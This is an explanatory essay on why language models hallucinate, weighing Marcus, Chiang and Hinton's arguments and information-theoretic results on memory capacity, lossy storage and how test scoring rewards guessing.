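Marcus's favourite example is a ChatGPT answer that a reader sent him in 2023. It stated that he had a pet chicken called Henrietta. He has no chicken, but Marcus, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* (2024), found a possible origin: an illustrator called Gary Oswalt worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. Several true associations could then have blended into the false sentence:

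- "Gary" appears near "Henrietta" in descriptions of Oswalt's book.
- "Henrietta" goes with hens, through the nest in the title and the first syllable of the name.
- Short biographies of authors often mention a pet.
- Gary Marcus is an author called Gary.

Each of the four associations is true of something, though presumably no text combined them all. Nothing would cause a system with separate records for the two Garys to move the hen from one to the other. But in a network whose concepts overlap, recalling one Gary can bring up traces of the other, which is the interference that Smith, Shock and colleagues describe.

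The explanation is plausible but untested. Marcus suggests only the connection with Oswalt's book, and he qualifies it with "perhaps"; the other associations are guesses about what else would be needed to produce the sentence. ChatGPT might have produced "Henrietta" without the book, because it is a likely name for a hen. A proper test would train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes text about the book, and count how often each one's output states that Marcus has a chicken.

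### Why a database can return nothing

Suppose a database has a table of pets, with a column each for owner, species and name. A query for Gary Marcus's pets returns the matching rows, and if there are none it returns nothing. A language model has no equivalent of the empty result. The probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens always add up to one, whatever the text so far:

$$\sum_x p(x \mid \text{text so far}) = 1.$$

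There is always a most likely next token, even if the model has learned nothing about the subject. *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023) adds that this token rarely begins an admission of ignorance, because when a sentence in the training text calls for a fact, the next words usually supply it.

| | Database | Language model without search |
|---|---|---|
| No information on the subject | Returns nothing | Still generates some wording |
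| Source of a fact | Can be kept beside the record | Not kept with the fact |
| Correcting a fact | Change one record | Usually needs further training |
| A question nobody planned for | Often has no suitable field | Often gives a useful answer |

The contrast between models and databases holds for how they store information, but much less for how they behave. Post-training can make "I don't know" a model's most likely response, as it evidently has for the cautious Gemini 4 Argon. And a database that contains a wrong birth date will return it without warning, while an empty result may mean only that nobody entered the row.

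### Marcus's remedy

Marcus wants AI in which facts are "first-class citizens", stored explicitly rather than produced as a by-product of training. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann, he proposes combining neural networks with classical AI, which uses explicit symbols and rules. The chess program Stockfish already does this, using a neural network to evaluate positions and ordinary code to track the board and, according to Marcus, list the possible moves. Similarly, a library catalogue could have prevented the errors in the *Chicago Sun-Times* summer reading list of 2025, which attributed books to real authors who never wrote them.

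The history of classical AI is a reason for caution. Quanta Magazine describes SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s that answered questions about a simulated tabletop of blocks. Hand-built models like this couldn't scale up to more realistic settings. Unlike the books in a library, the things people ask a chatbot about can't all be listed.

The combination is powerful where explicit rules cover the subject. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts AI models, which are "fuzzy and statistical", with Lean's checker, which applies its rules literally. The checker supplies what is missing according to step 5. Mathematics is unusually suited to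 this, however, because a proof contains everything the checker needs. To check a claim about someone's pets, software would need evidence from outside the text.

### Chiang's photocopier

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins with a photocopier at a German construction company. In 2013, workers there copied a floor plan with three rooms, labelled 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three labels read 14.13. The machine compressed its scans by storing one version of any areas that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as the same. The error was harder to notice because the wrong numbers were readable, not smudged.

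The copier used lossy compression, which saves space by permanently discarding some information, as JPEG does with photographs. Chiang then imagines someone who is about to lose the internet and must fit the whole web onto a server with 1% of the necessary space. An algorithm could store the statistical regularities in the text and answer questions with the gist, but not with exact quotes. Chiang thinks ChatGPT is much like this and that its hallucinations are compression artifacts. Like the wrong room sizes, they are plausible enough that a reader has to compare them with the original to find them.

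Chiang's comparison explains well why a false answer can look as clear as a true one, but it is less accurate about what a model retains. His imagined server can never return an exact quotation, while language models sometimes can. Marcus points to about a hundred examples from the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, including one in which ChatGPT reproduced whole stretches of an article from a short prompt. The loss is therefore very uneven, and a model may keep some passages almost intact but lose a birthday that appeared only once in its training data.

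These examples also count against an objection from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. In a talk in Toronto in October 2023, Hinton said that models can't be pasting together text from the web, because they store weights, not text. Marcus replied that he had always meant "pastiche" as an analogy, and that weights can hold enough information to reconstruct long passages. Hinton is right about how models store information, but that doesn't determine how much of the text they can reproduce.

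Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, treats everything people have written as one random example of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and generating text adds randomness back. On this view, generation isn't meant to restore the original text, but it can still get facts wrong. The rest of the text doesn't determine a person's birth date, so if training discards the date along with the randomness, generation will put another date in its place.

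### Can a summary contain understanding?

Chiang himself raises the stronger objection that the best way to compress a text may be to understand it. A file of a million worked sums takes up far more space than a calculator program that can regenerate them. Hinton makes a similar argument in a 2023 *New Yorker* profile, which Scanlan annotated, saying that a system has to understand what a text means to predict the next word really well.

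Chiang replied in 2023 that GPT-3 had clearly not worked out arithmetic. It could usually add or subtract two-digit numbers, but got only 10% of five-digit problems right and seemed not to carry the one. That evidence is now badly out of date. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers to verify every step of the Riemann proof. Superficial imitation of mathematical text would probably not produce a proof that passes those checks.

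However, better understanding does little to help a model recall a birth date. A model that has learned addition doesn't need to store the sums it has read, because it can work them out again, but it can't derive when Adam Kalai was born. A model may therefore understand a lot and still lose facts in storage. The loss matters most for arbitrary facts, which tests such as AA-Omniscience contain in large numbers.

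Chiang also said his analogy would stop applying if models produced text as good as the text they learned from. A practical sign would be companies using that text to train new models. This has happened, as with the distilled DeepSeek models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. But it isn't a good test of factual memory, because generated text can teach a model to reason without containing any fact that the older model had lost.

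### Do people do the same?

Hinton also argues that human memory works by reconstruction. In a lecture in Hobart in January 2026, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he used the example of John Dean, who testified under oath about the Watergate scandal without knowing that tapes existed. Dean described meetings that never took place, giving details that were plausible given what he knew. In Hinton's account, people build a story when they remember, instead of fetching a memory like a file. The story comes from connections in the brain that the event changed and later learning changed further.

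Marcus replies that the same kind of error can have different causes, and that people rarely invent things wholesale. He says he has never met anyone who would make up a pet chicken for him except as a joke. His claim about people is too strong. Dean's meetings seem to have been fairly wholesale inventions, and so are the explanations that some split-brain patients give. The two halves of these patients' brains can't communicate, and a patient may confidently explain an action that an experimenter secretly prompted. Marcus's point about causes is stronger, since similar errors don't establish a shared mechanism.

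Even if Hinton is right, he accepts step 3 of the argument rather than refuting it. His comparison is a good answer to anyone who concludes that a system with reconstructive memory can't understand anything, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a citation exists. People keep diaries and court records because they know memory is unreliable, and Marcus recommends something similar for machines.

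Scott Alexander made a related argument in 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Marcus had listed foolish mistakes by GPT models as evidence that they lacked a world model. Alexander replied that people may not have a neat one either. He thinks the brain starts with simple pattern-matching and builds up layers of abstraction until some of them work approximately like a world model. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. Nobody would conclude from this that the child lacked some essential mental faculty that adults have.

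Evidence from one child is anecdotal, and the questions tested practical reasoning more than memory for facts. The logical point is still sound, because mistakes can come from a poor world model as easily as from having none, and a list of them can't show which is the cause. Alexander was cautious about the positive case, giving his own theory of the brain about a 50% chance of being right.

### Boards, maps and chess games

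Better evidence comes from looking inside a model. Researchers often do this with a probe, a small program trained to read a quantity, such as a city's latitude, from the model's internal activity. If a simple probe succeeds on cities it wasn't trained on, the model must contain information about where cities are.

Marcus accepts one result of this general kind as solid. In January 2023, researchers reported that a model trained on the board game Othello kept a representation of the board. When he wrote in 2025, he knew of no comparable success in more complicated games or open-ended settings.

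In a 2023 paper, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark report that language models represent places and dates, and take this as support for "literal world models". Marcus doesn't dispute the measurements in *muddles about models* (2023), but he objects to this interpretation. Texts about Dallas and Austin both mention Texas, he argues, so some geography is bound to show up in the statistics, and researchers extracted similar information with much simpler methods in 2009 and 2017. The recovered map also puts a number of North American cities in the Atlantic.

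Marcus's colleague Ernest Davis suggested testing whether the model uses its map by asking it how far a city that the map puts in the ocean is from a correctly placed one. If the model relies on the map, its answer should be wrong by a matching amount. Davis strongly expected that it wouldn't be, but didn't report trying the test. The test would need some care, because the probe, rather than the model, might have misplaced the city. But evidence that a model contains information is much more convincing when changes in that information also change the model's answers.

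Marcus's best evidence for the opposing view comes from chess. He says language models play the opening well because the same moves recur in countless recorded games. By the middle of a game, the position is usually new, and the models begin to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. In 2025, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to play illegal moves after as few as four moves. A system that updated an accurate board after each move and consulted it before the next would not make illegal moves.

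These results are compatible, because a model can represent an Othello board well and a chess board badly. How much they prove also depends on what "world model" means, and *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* notes that AI researchers have no agreed definition. Marcus wants something like a video game engine, with separate entities and their properties. He mentions a DeepMind paper with a looser definition that only requires a world model to predict the next state from the current state and an action. A neural network could meet that definition without containing anything Marcus would recognise as a record.

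Neither kind of experiment has much bearing on how well a model recalls individual facts, such as birthdays. A model with a perfect map could still fail to recall who was mayor of a small town, and a model that loses track of a chess game could still be excellent at recalling dates. Chess requires a model to follow a situation as it changes, while closed-book questions mostly require it to recall facts from its training data.

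### What would count against the argument?

The argument has to explain why models answer most everyday questions correctly. Marcus's explanation is that what people write usually matches the facts. Writers say Dallas is in Texas because it is, so a model that imitates their wording will normally be correct too. He also expects accuracy to rise with more data. He told the World Science Festival that this was always obvious, and in 2022 he agreed with Alexander that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right. Rising accuracy therefore doesn't count against his argument, but the argument also fits flat accuracy, so neither result supports it much.

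It becomes easier to test when it is divided into separate claims:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage is lossy | Models miss some facts they trained on, especially rare ones | Some passages survive almost word for word |
| Models have no world model | Illegal chess moves | The Othello result; perhaps the maps and dates |
| Scaling cannot help | Larger models don't reliably guess less | Larger models recall more facts |

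The claim that storage is lossy is the best supported of these, at least for rare facts. In Hron and colleagues' experiment, adding facts without adding parameters made recall worse, as Chiang's picture of limited space would predict. Smith, Shock and colleagues' formula, in which larger models recall rarer material, also fits that picture. But lossy storage alone doesn't explain why a model missing a fact would give a false answer instead of none.

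Given the Othello result, the claim that models have no world model is too sweeping, unless "world model" is defined to exclude learned representations. A more modest claim is that their internal models are patchy and unreliable. Communications of the ACM's *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn't Have a Coherent Understanding* reports research along these lines, in which even the best models formed no true model of the world's rules and could fail unexpectedly on similar tasks.

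Scaling can reduce hallucination, but it may well be unable to eliminate it. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), Marcus described the current approach as having reached a plateau. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience has risen steeply since then, although better training probably contributed as well as size. Marcus also says in the essay that the unreliability of generative AI can never be solved, given how it works. Progress short of perfection can't refute that claim, but the claim matters less in practice if the remaining errors become rare enough.

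### What the argument predicts that its rivals do not

The rival explanations are that training and test scoring reward guessing, and that a model sometimes fails to recall a fact it has stored. These and the summarising explanation all predict plausible false answers, so the details of the errors help more in choosing between them than the fact that errors occur.

One difference between guessing and blending is the kind of false answer each predicts. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026) compares a model to a student who doesn't know a name and writes "John Smith", the most common one. Blending predicts a more specific detail that belongs to a similar subject, such as another Gary's hen. The two overlap, since a model with only vague associations would also fall back on common names. To support blending, researchers would have to show that rare false details come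 from particular similar subjects in the training text more often than expected by chance. Henrietta is an example of what such a case might look like, but one unexplained sentence can't establish the pattern.

The argument also implies that no change of prompt or extra reasoning will recover a detail lost in storage. Some errors clearly have another cause, since a little reasoning, without search, let GPT-5 recover many SimpleQA answers it had first missed.

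Step 5 is hard to defend if it means that a model has no signal of which of its answers are well supported. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined many more questions than Gemini 3 Pro but gave almost as many correct answers. Unless new knowledge made up for correct answers lost by declining, the model must have had some usable signal of which answers were doubtful. Such a signal is much weaker than a check against evidence, but it is more than Marcus allows when he writes that models don't know truth from falsehood.

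The most distinctive prediction is about sources. Under the rival explanations, a model that never guessed and never failed to recall a fact it held would have nothing left to fix. If Marcus and Chiang are right about storage, that model would still have no record of where it learned each fact. When asked for a source, it would have to reconstruct the reference from the same associations as the answer, so the reference would need checking too.

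## Why would a compressed memory give a false answer instead of none?

Two papers use information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending information, to explain how a memory that is too small can give false answers. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) calculate how many wrong answers an overfull memory must give if it has to answer every question. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) prove that under certain conditions a small memory works best when it gives some false claims exactly the same high score as true ones. (The two Guos are different people.) Both results concern ideal memories filled with random facts, and the evidence that chatbots behave this way is weaker than the proofs.

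### How much fits in a parameter

Memory is measured in bits, and one bit can store the answer to one yes-or-no question. A fact with $K$ equally likely values takes $\log_2 K$ bits to store, which is 3.32 for a digit from 0 to 9 and about 8.5 for a birthday.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of fact a model can store. They invented up to 10 million people, gave each a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on short biographies. Each person's details come to 47.6 bits, not counting the name. Because the details are random, a model can predict them only if it has stored them. After training on each fact 1,000 times, the models could store about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. A birth date has 67,200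 possible values, so storing one takes about 16 bits, or the capacity of about eight parameters.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 random tokens, each string containing 704 bits of information. The models memorised small sets of strings completely, but with larger sets the total amount memorised levelled off.

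The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues counted every bit of meaningless text. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the names and personal details, although their models also had to learn the English sentences around them. Allen-Zhu and Li also checked that, after some further training, the models could use most of what they had stored to answer questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take a model with about a trillion parameters 100 passes over the data.

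Two of Allen-Zhu and Li's other results matter when comparing released models. First, models lost almost no knowledge when their parameters were rounded to 8 bits, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The smaller models in Dasu and colleagues' test of impossible requests ran at 4 bits, so they may have lost some knowledge. Second, the capacity of mixture-of-experts models depended mainly on their total size. A model that used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token held just 1.3 times less knowledge than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters.

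### Why rare facts get so little of it

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Models many times that size still get birthdays wrong, so they must devote far less than their full capacity to such facts.

One reason is that a model stores less when it sees each fact less often. With 100 exposures to each fact instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. At 100 exposures, capacity for the useful biographies fell by a further factor of 20 when seven-eighths of the training text described 100 million other invented people, who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. Filler that repeated the same few facts did no harm. The loss shrank to a factor of two when Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker in front of each useful text, much as a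 web address identifies a page from Wikipedia.

Another reason is that models train on far more text than they can store. Morris and colleagues mention a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has one bit of capacity for every 520 tokens. When they trained small models on real web text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more text, the models retained less about individual passages and learned patterns that many passages share. Those patterns make a model useful, but they can't supply a specific fact such as a person's birthday.

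*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model gains most by learning grammar first, because grammar helps to predict every sentence. Common facts come next, and rare facts get whatever room remains. In the paper's experiments, models of each size failed to learn facts that appeared less often than a certain threshold. Guo and Li report that below this threshold, the largest model, with about 253 million parameters, got only about 40% right for people who appeared four times in training, and that its errors were well-formed false profiles rather than blanks.

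Guo and Li describe this as a shortage of capacity, but that seems unlikely for the largest model. The 400,000 profiles were modelled on Allen-Zhu and Li's, so they should contain roughly 19 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model had room for about 500 million bits. Four appearances were probably too few for training to store the facts. The effect is the same for someone asking a question, but adding parameters helps only if the model runs out of space.

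### How many answers must be wrong

Wang and colleagues imagine a list of $N$ questions, each with $K$ possible answers, one of which is picked at random to be right. A learner sees $M$ of the questions with their answers and can keep at most $B$ bits of information about the answers. It must then answer every question on the list. The share it gets wrong, $\mathcal{E}$, satisfies

$$\mathcal{E} \ge s\,\delta^{\star}(r) + (1-s)\,\frac{K-1}{K}, \qquad \text{where } s = \frac{M}{N} \text{ and } r = \frac{B}{M}.$$

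The second term covers the questions that the learner never saw. It has seen a share $s$ of the list, so these make up the other $1-s$, and a guess among $K$ answers is wrong with probability $(K-1)/K$. The first term covers the questions it did see. $r$ is the number of bits available for each of them, and $\delta^{\star}(r)$ is the smallest share of wrong answers that any method of storage can achieve with $r$ bits per fact. To find it, one solves a standard formula for the number of bits per fact needed to keep the share of errors down to $D$:

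$$R_K(D) = \log_2 K - h(D) - D\log_2(K-1), \qquad h(D) = -D\log_2 D-(1-D)\log_2(1-D).$$

With ten possible answers, a learner needs 3.32 bits per fact to make no errors. With half as much, 1.66 bits, the minimum error rate is $D = 0.262$, because 3.32 − 0.83 − 0.83 = 1.66. The learner will therefore recall at least 26% of the facts it has seen incorrectly.

A simpler learner could use the same space to store half the facts exactly and guess the rest. It would get 45% wrong, compared with 26% for the method that stores a little about every fact. But its stored answers could be distinguished from its guesses, so if it were allowed to decline, it could avoid wrong answers entirely. The other method's answers are all about equally doubtful. If only right answers count, the best use of a small memory is still to store a little about every fact, even though any answer may then be wrong.

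Wang and colleagues' own example has 5,000 questions, ten possible answers and 160 bits of memory, enough to store 48 answers exactly:

| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Seen facts wrong, at best | All questions wrong, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1% | 89% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65% | 88% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83% | 83% |

As the learner receives more data, its record of each fact gets worse, much as it did for Hron and colleagues' models, but its total score improves slightly. Wang and colleagues point out that more data need not make an ideal learner worse overall, because it can always ignore some of the data.

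### Teaching models random digits

To test the idea on real models, Wang and colleagues invented names, assigned each a random digit, and taught the pairs to existing models. They used LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable parameters, called an adapter, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The adapter's "rank" sets its size. These are the error rates for Qwen3-8B on names it had been taught, where pure guessing would give 90%:

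| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 2,048 | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| 8,192 | 70% | 38% | 11% |
| 28,672 | 88% | 86% | 71% |

Errors rise with the number of facts, but larger adapters can hold more facts before this happens. A bigger base model also helped somewhat. With rank-16 adapters and 8,192 facts, Qwen3-32B got 29% wrong, compared with 38% for the 8B model.

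The error rate rises with the number of facts, as it would in a memory filling up, but it rises faster than a fixed amount of space would explain. By the formula above, the rank-4 adapter held at least 5,000 bits when it got 12% of 2,048 facts wrong. An ideal memory of 5,000 bits would get 54% wrong with 8,192 facts and 73% wrong with 28,672. The adapter got 70% and 88% wrong.

Too little training is a more likely cause. The 8B model was trained on each fact only about 20 times, in two sentences repeated over ten passes. Guo and Li trained rank-4 adapters for 80 passes on a model a quarter of the size, and by their figures these held about 35,000 bits, more than the 27,000 needed for all 8,192 digits. Morris and colleagues also found that one model stored less in total when trained on their largest sets of strings, and they expect longer training would have closed the gap.

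Lost storage also can't explain why the wording of a question mattered. A distilled DeepSeek model that had learned 2,048 facts got 5% wrong when asked directly and 20% to 24% wrong when the question was phrased differently, although the information was in its parameters in both cases. Wang and colleagues treat the adapter's rank as only a rough stand-in for $B$ and don't claim a numerical match. Their experiments show that models can make errors on facts they have been taught, and make them more often when taught more facts, but don't show that a lack of space was the reason.

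### Knowing which facts are in the memory

Wang and colleagues' learner must answer every question, so their result doesn't explain why a learner that could decline wouldn't do so. In their main formula, the learner also gets a list of the questions it has seen, which doesn't count toward its memory. A model has no such list unless it stores one, and the list can take more space than the answers. For 50 facts among 5,000 questions, the list takes about 400 bits and the answers take 166.

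Guo and Li study this kind of record by treating memory as a test of membership. Given a claim, such as "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July", the memory returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the claim is to be among the known facts. To make declining as easy as possible, they assume that every claim outside the known facts is false, so an ideal model could reject everything it hadn't learned. Programmers have used a simple version of such a test, the Bloom filter, since 1970. It takes much less space than a full list and never rejects an item on the list, but it accepts some items that aren't.

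Suppose there are $u$ plausible claims, $n$ of them true, and the memory accepts every true claim and a share $\varepsilon$ of the false ones. If true claims are rare, it accepts about $\varepsilon u$ claims in total. Any one state of the memory works for every list of $n$ facts that lies entirely within those $\varepsilon u$ claims, and a random list does so with probability of about $\varepsilon^n$. To be ready for any list, the memory therefore needs at least $(1/\varepsilon)^n$ different states, which takes

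$$\log_2 (1/\varepsilon)^n = n\log_2(1/\varepsilon) \text{ bits, or } \log_2(1/\varepsilon) \text{ per fact.}$$

Accepting 1% of false claims takes 6.6 bits per fact, and accepting 0.1% takes 10. Even 0.1% can be a lot of falsehoods. With a million facts among a billion plausible claims, the figures are:

| False claims accepted | Bits per fact (formula) | Bits per fact (exact count) | Number of falsehoods accepted |
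|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 100 million |
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.6 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 9.4 | 1 million |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 10.9 | 100,000 |
| None | unlimited | 11.4 | 0 |

At 0.1%, a claim that passes the test is as likely to be false as true. The formula becomes too pessimistic from about that point because it assumes true claims are rare even among those the memory accepts.

Guo and Li conclude that removing every falsehood would take unlimited memory, but this is true only if the number of plausible claims grows without limit. Among a billion claims, a perfect record takes 11.4 bits per fact, hardly more than a record that accepts 0.01% of false claims. Among a trillion, a perfect record needs about 21 bits per fact. The theory is therefore most worrying for things people can make up endlessly, such as papers, software packages and people.

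A memory that rarely accepts a wrong answer can still give a false answer to most questions. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person the memory has no record of, and the memory tests all 365 dates. If each date has a 1% chance of being accepted by mistake, the memory will accept at least one 97% of the time. At 0.1%, it will accept at least one 31% of the time. A system that states any date it accepts would therefore often give a false birthday for such a person.

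### Why the false claims score as high as the true ones

The general version of Guo and Li's result covers memories that return any score, not only "accept" or "reject". The cost per fact is then a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) = \sum_x \mu_K(x)\log_2\frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}.$$

Here $\mu_K(x)$ is the share of facts that get the score $x$, and $\mu_N(x)$ is the share of false claims that get it. The fraction shows how much more common a score is among facts than among false claims, and the formula averages its logarithm over the facts. If facts and false claims get the same scores equally often, the scores don't distinguish them and the formula gives zero. In the simple case, every fact gets "accept" and a share $\varepsilon$ of false claims does too, so the formula gives $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ again.

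Guo and Li prove that the best way for a small memory to score claims under log loss is to give every fact the same high score and each false claim either that score or zero. Log loss is a standard penalty that grows without limit as a fact's score approaches 0 or a false claim's score approaches 1. With 3 bits per fact, one false claim in eight gets the high score. Because these false claims score the same as the facts, rather than somewhere in the middle, a developer can't set a threshold that makes the model decline them without also declining the facts.

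If a false claim gets a score that no fact ever gets, that score already marks it as false, so the memory may as well score it zero. The remaining false claims can't be distinguished from facts, so they must get the same score as the facts. Forgetting a fact completely would mean scoring it zero, which would make the log loss infinite.

So the result depends on the penalty. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, a follow-up that shares an author with Guo and Li's paper, give a formula for what happens if the memory may reject some facts:

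$$\beta \ge \exp\!\left(-\frac{R+h(\alpha)}{\alpha}\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the shares of facts and false claims, respectively, that the memory accepts, and $R$ is its information per fact. Both $R$ and $h$ are in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). With 4 bits per fact, a memory that accepts every fact must accept at least 6% of false claims. If it accepts only half the facts, the minimum drops to 0.1%. In the example of a billion claims, this would lower the minimum number of accepted falsehoods from about 63 million to 1 million.

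A small memory can therefore give blanks instead of false answers, but it then also gives blanks for many questions it could have answered correctly. Hallucination is the best use of limited space only if the penalty for forgetting a fact is extremely high. Developers have to make this choice during training, because once a false claim and a fact have the same score, no later filter can use that score to tell them apart. Guo and Li therefore recommend putting more weight on rejecting false claims in training.

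### Letter strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested the prediction on very small models, which had to distinguish 15,145 random 15-letter strings from all other strings of that length. The models had between 0.6 and 2.2 parameters for each of the 15,145 strings. Most false strings scored close to zero, but a visible share scored as high as the true ones, as the theory predicts. The models used about 12% more information than an ideal memory with the same average errors would need.

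In one run, a memory would have needed at least 1.6 bits per string to make as few errors as the model did. An ideal memory of that size would give about a third of false strings the same score as the true ones. Guo and Li then counted errors on true strings four times as heavily, which pushed the model to recognise every true string and made it accept more false ones. The minimum fell to 1.3 bits, and the share of false strings that an ideal memory would score the same as true ones rose to 40%.

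They then used LoRA to teach a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model 10,000 real ISBNs, the 13-digit numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs began with the same digits as real ones and had a valid check digit, so the model could hardly spot them by their form. Other runs used random 13-digit numbers. Across all 12 runs, the models used 14% to 22% more information than the minimum, with similar results for real ISBNs and random numbers. In one ISBN run, the model kept about 3.4 bits per number. Even an ideal memory of that size would have to accept about 9% of false ISBNs if it recognised all the real ones.

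These experiments support the theory well for the task it describes, but that task is quite different from what a chatbot does. The models learned from examples labelled true and false and returned scores, whereas a chatbot learns mostly from unlabelled text and writes an answer.

The percentages compare each model with an ideal memory that makes the same errors. A low percentage means that the model wastes little of the information it keeps, but it may still keep less than it could. The adapters held only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, about a tenth of what the small models held.

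### What more parameters would buy

In Guo and Li's simple case, each extra bit per fact halves the share of false claims that the memory accepts. Doubling the bits per fact would reduce that share from 10% to 1%, and doubling them again would reduce it to 0.01%. But the last errors take the most memory to remove. In the example of a billion claims, the first 6.6 bits per fact remove about 990 million falsehoods, while the last 2 bits remove only a million. Training for a low average error therefore does little to favor using those last bits.

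If capacity grew and the list of facts stayed the same, larger models should become much better at rejecting false claims. Yet they don't reliably guess less when they lack an answer. One possible explanation is that a larger model also learns more facts. Smith and colleagues, who explain recall by interference between stored concepts, found that larger models can recall more of the rarely cited papers. If a model has twice the capacity and stores twice as many facts, the number of bits per fact doesn't change, and neither does the share of false claims it accepts. This explanation would fit the evidence on size and abstention, but none of these papers tests it.

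If ten answers all follow from one fact, a model can save space by storing only that fact and the rule for deriving them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the error rate on 8,192 questions fell from 45% to 9% when each base fact determined about ten of the answers. With 28,672 questions, it fell from 87% to 56%.

Xu and colleagues show that learning rules and storing arbitrary facts use the same limited capacity, so improving at one can make a model worse at the other. In their experiments, adding rule-based facts to the training data didn't always help a model tell true from false among arbitrary facts. This tradeoff was smaller in larger models.

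### Are released models anywhere near these limits?

Wang and colleagues' bound and Guo and Li's theorem set a minimum for the errors that a memory of a given size makes on random facts. A real model can do much worse for other reasons, such as poor training or failure to recall what it has stored.

Real facts are also less random than the theories assume. A person's name is a clue to their likely nationality, and an author's field is a clue to the journals they publish in. Such clues let a model get some answers right without storing them, but they also make some false answers more plausible. Neither theory covers errors in the training text or facts that appear there only once, and facts that never appear are simply treated as guesses or as false.

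The largest unknown is how much of their memory released models devote to a given kind of fact. Nobody has measured this for a commercial model, so nobody can use either formula to predict a hallucination rate.

Some evidence suggests that at least one leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, was not at Guo and Li's optimum. If its false answers on AA-Omniscience had looked exactly like its true ones, extra caution that removed 17 of its 39 wrong answers per hundred questions would also have removed about 24 of its 56 right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 17 fewer wrong answers but only one fewer right answer. New knowledge could have made up for the lost right answers, but only if it added almost exactly as many as the caution removed.

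## Do training statistics and test scoring reward guessing?

Training statistics and test scoring both reward guessing. During pretraining, a model learns to state facts about as often as its training text does, even when it has never seen the fact in question. Most tests of finished models give a guess some chance of earning a point but give no credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, combined these arguments in a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. Their argument about pretraining is a theorem, but their argument about scoring depends on how developers respond to tests, and the evidence for it is less direct.

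### From classifying statements to generating them

A model trained only on true text could in principle avoid every error by answering "I don't know" to everything or by repeating training documents word for word. But pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities of ordinary text, and a model that did either would match them poorly.

To show that a model with well-matched probabilities will still make errors, Kalai and colleagues turn it into a classifier. Take a set of plausible statements, of which $|V|$ are valid and $|E|$ are errors, and suppose the training text contains only valid ones. The classifier faces a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text and the other half are random errors. It has to label each one as valid or not. Any language model can do this if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability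 above $1/|E|$. The theorem is then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the chance that the model generates an error, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that it misclassifies ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"), and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated it is.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model must give that statement a probability above $1/|E|$. The statement makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there. If the classifier instead rejects valid statements that make up 30% of ordinary text, those statements make up 15% of the test. A calibrated model still gives about 30% of its probability to statements below the threshold. Few of these are valid, and each gets at most $1/|E|$,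 so nearly all of the 30% must go to errors.

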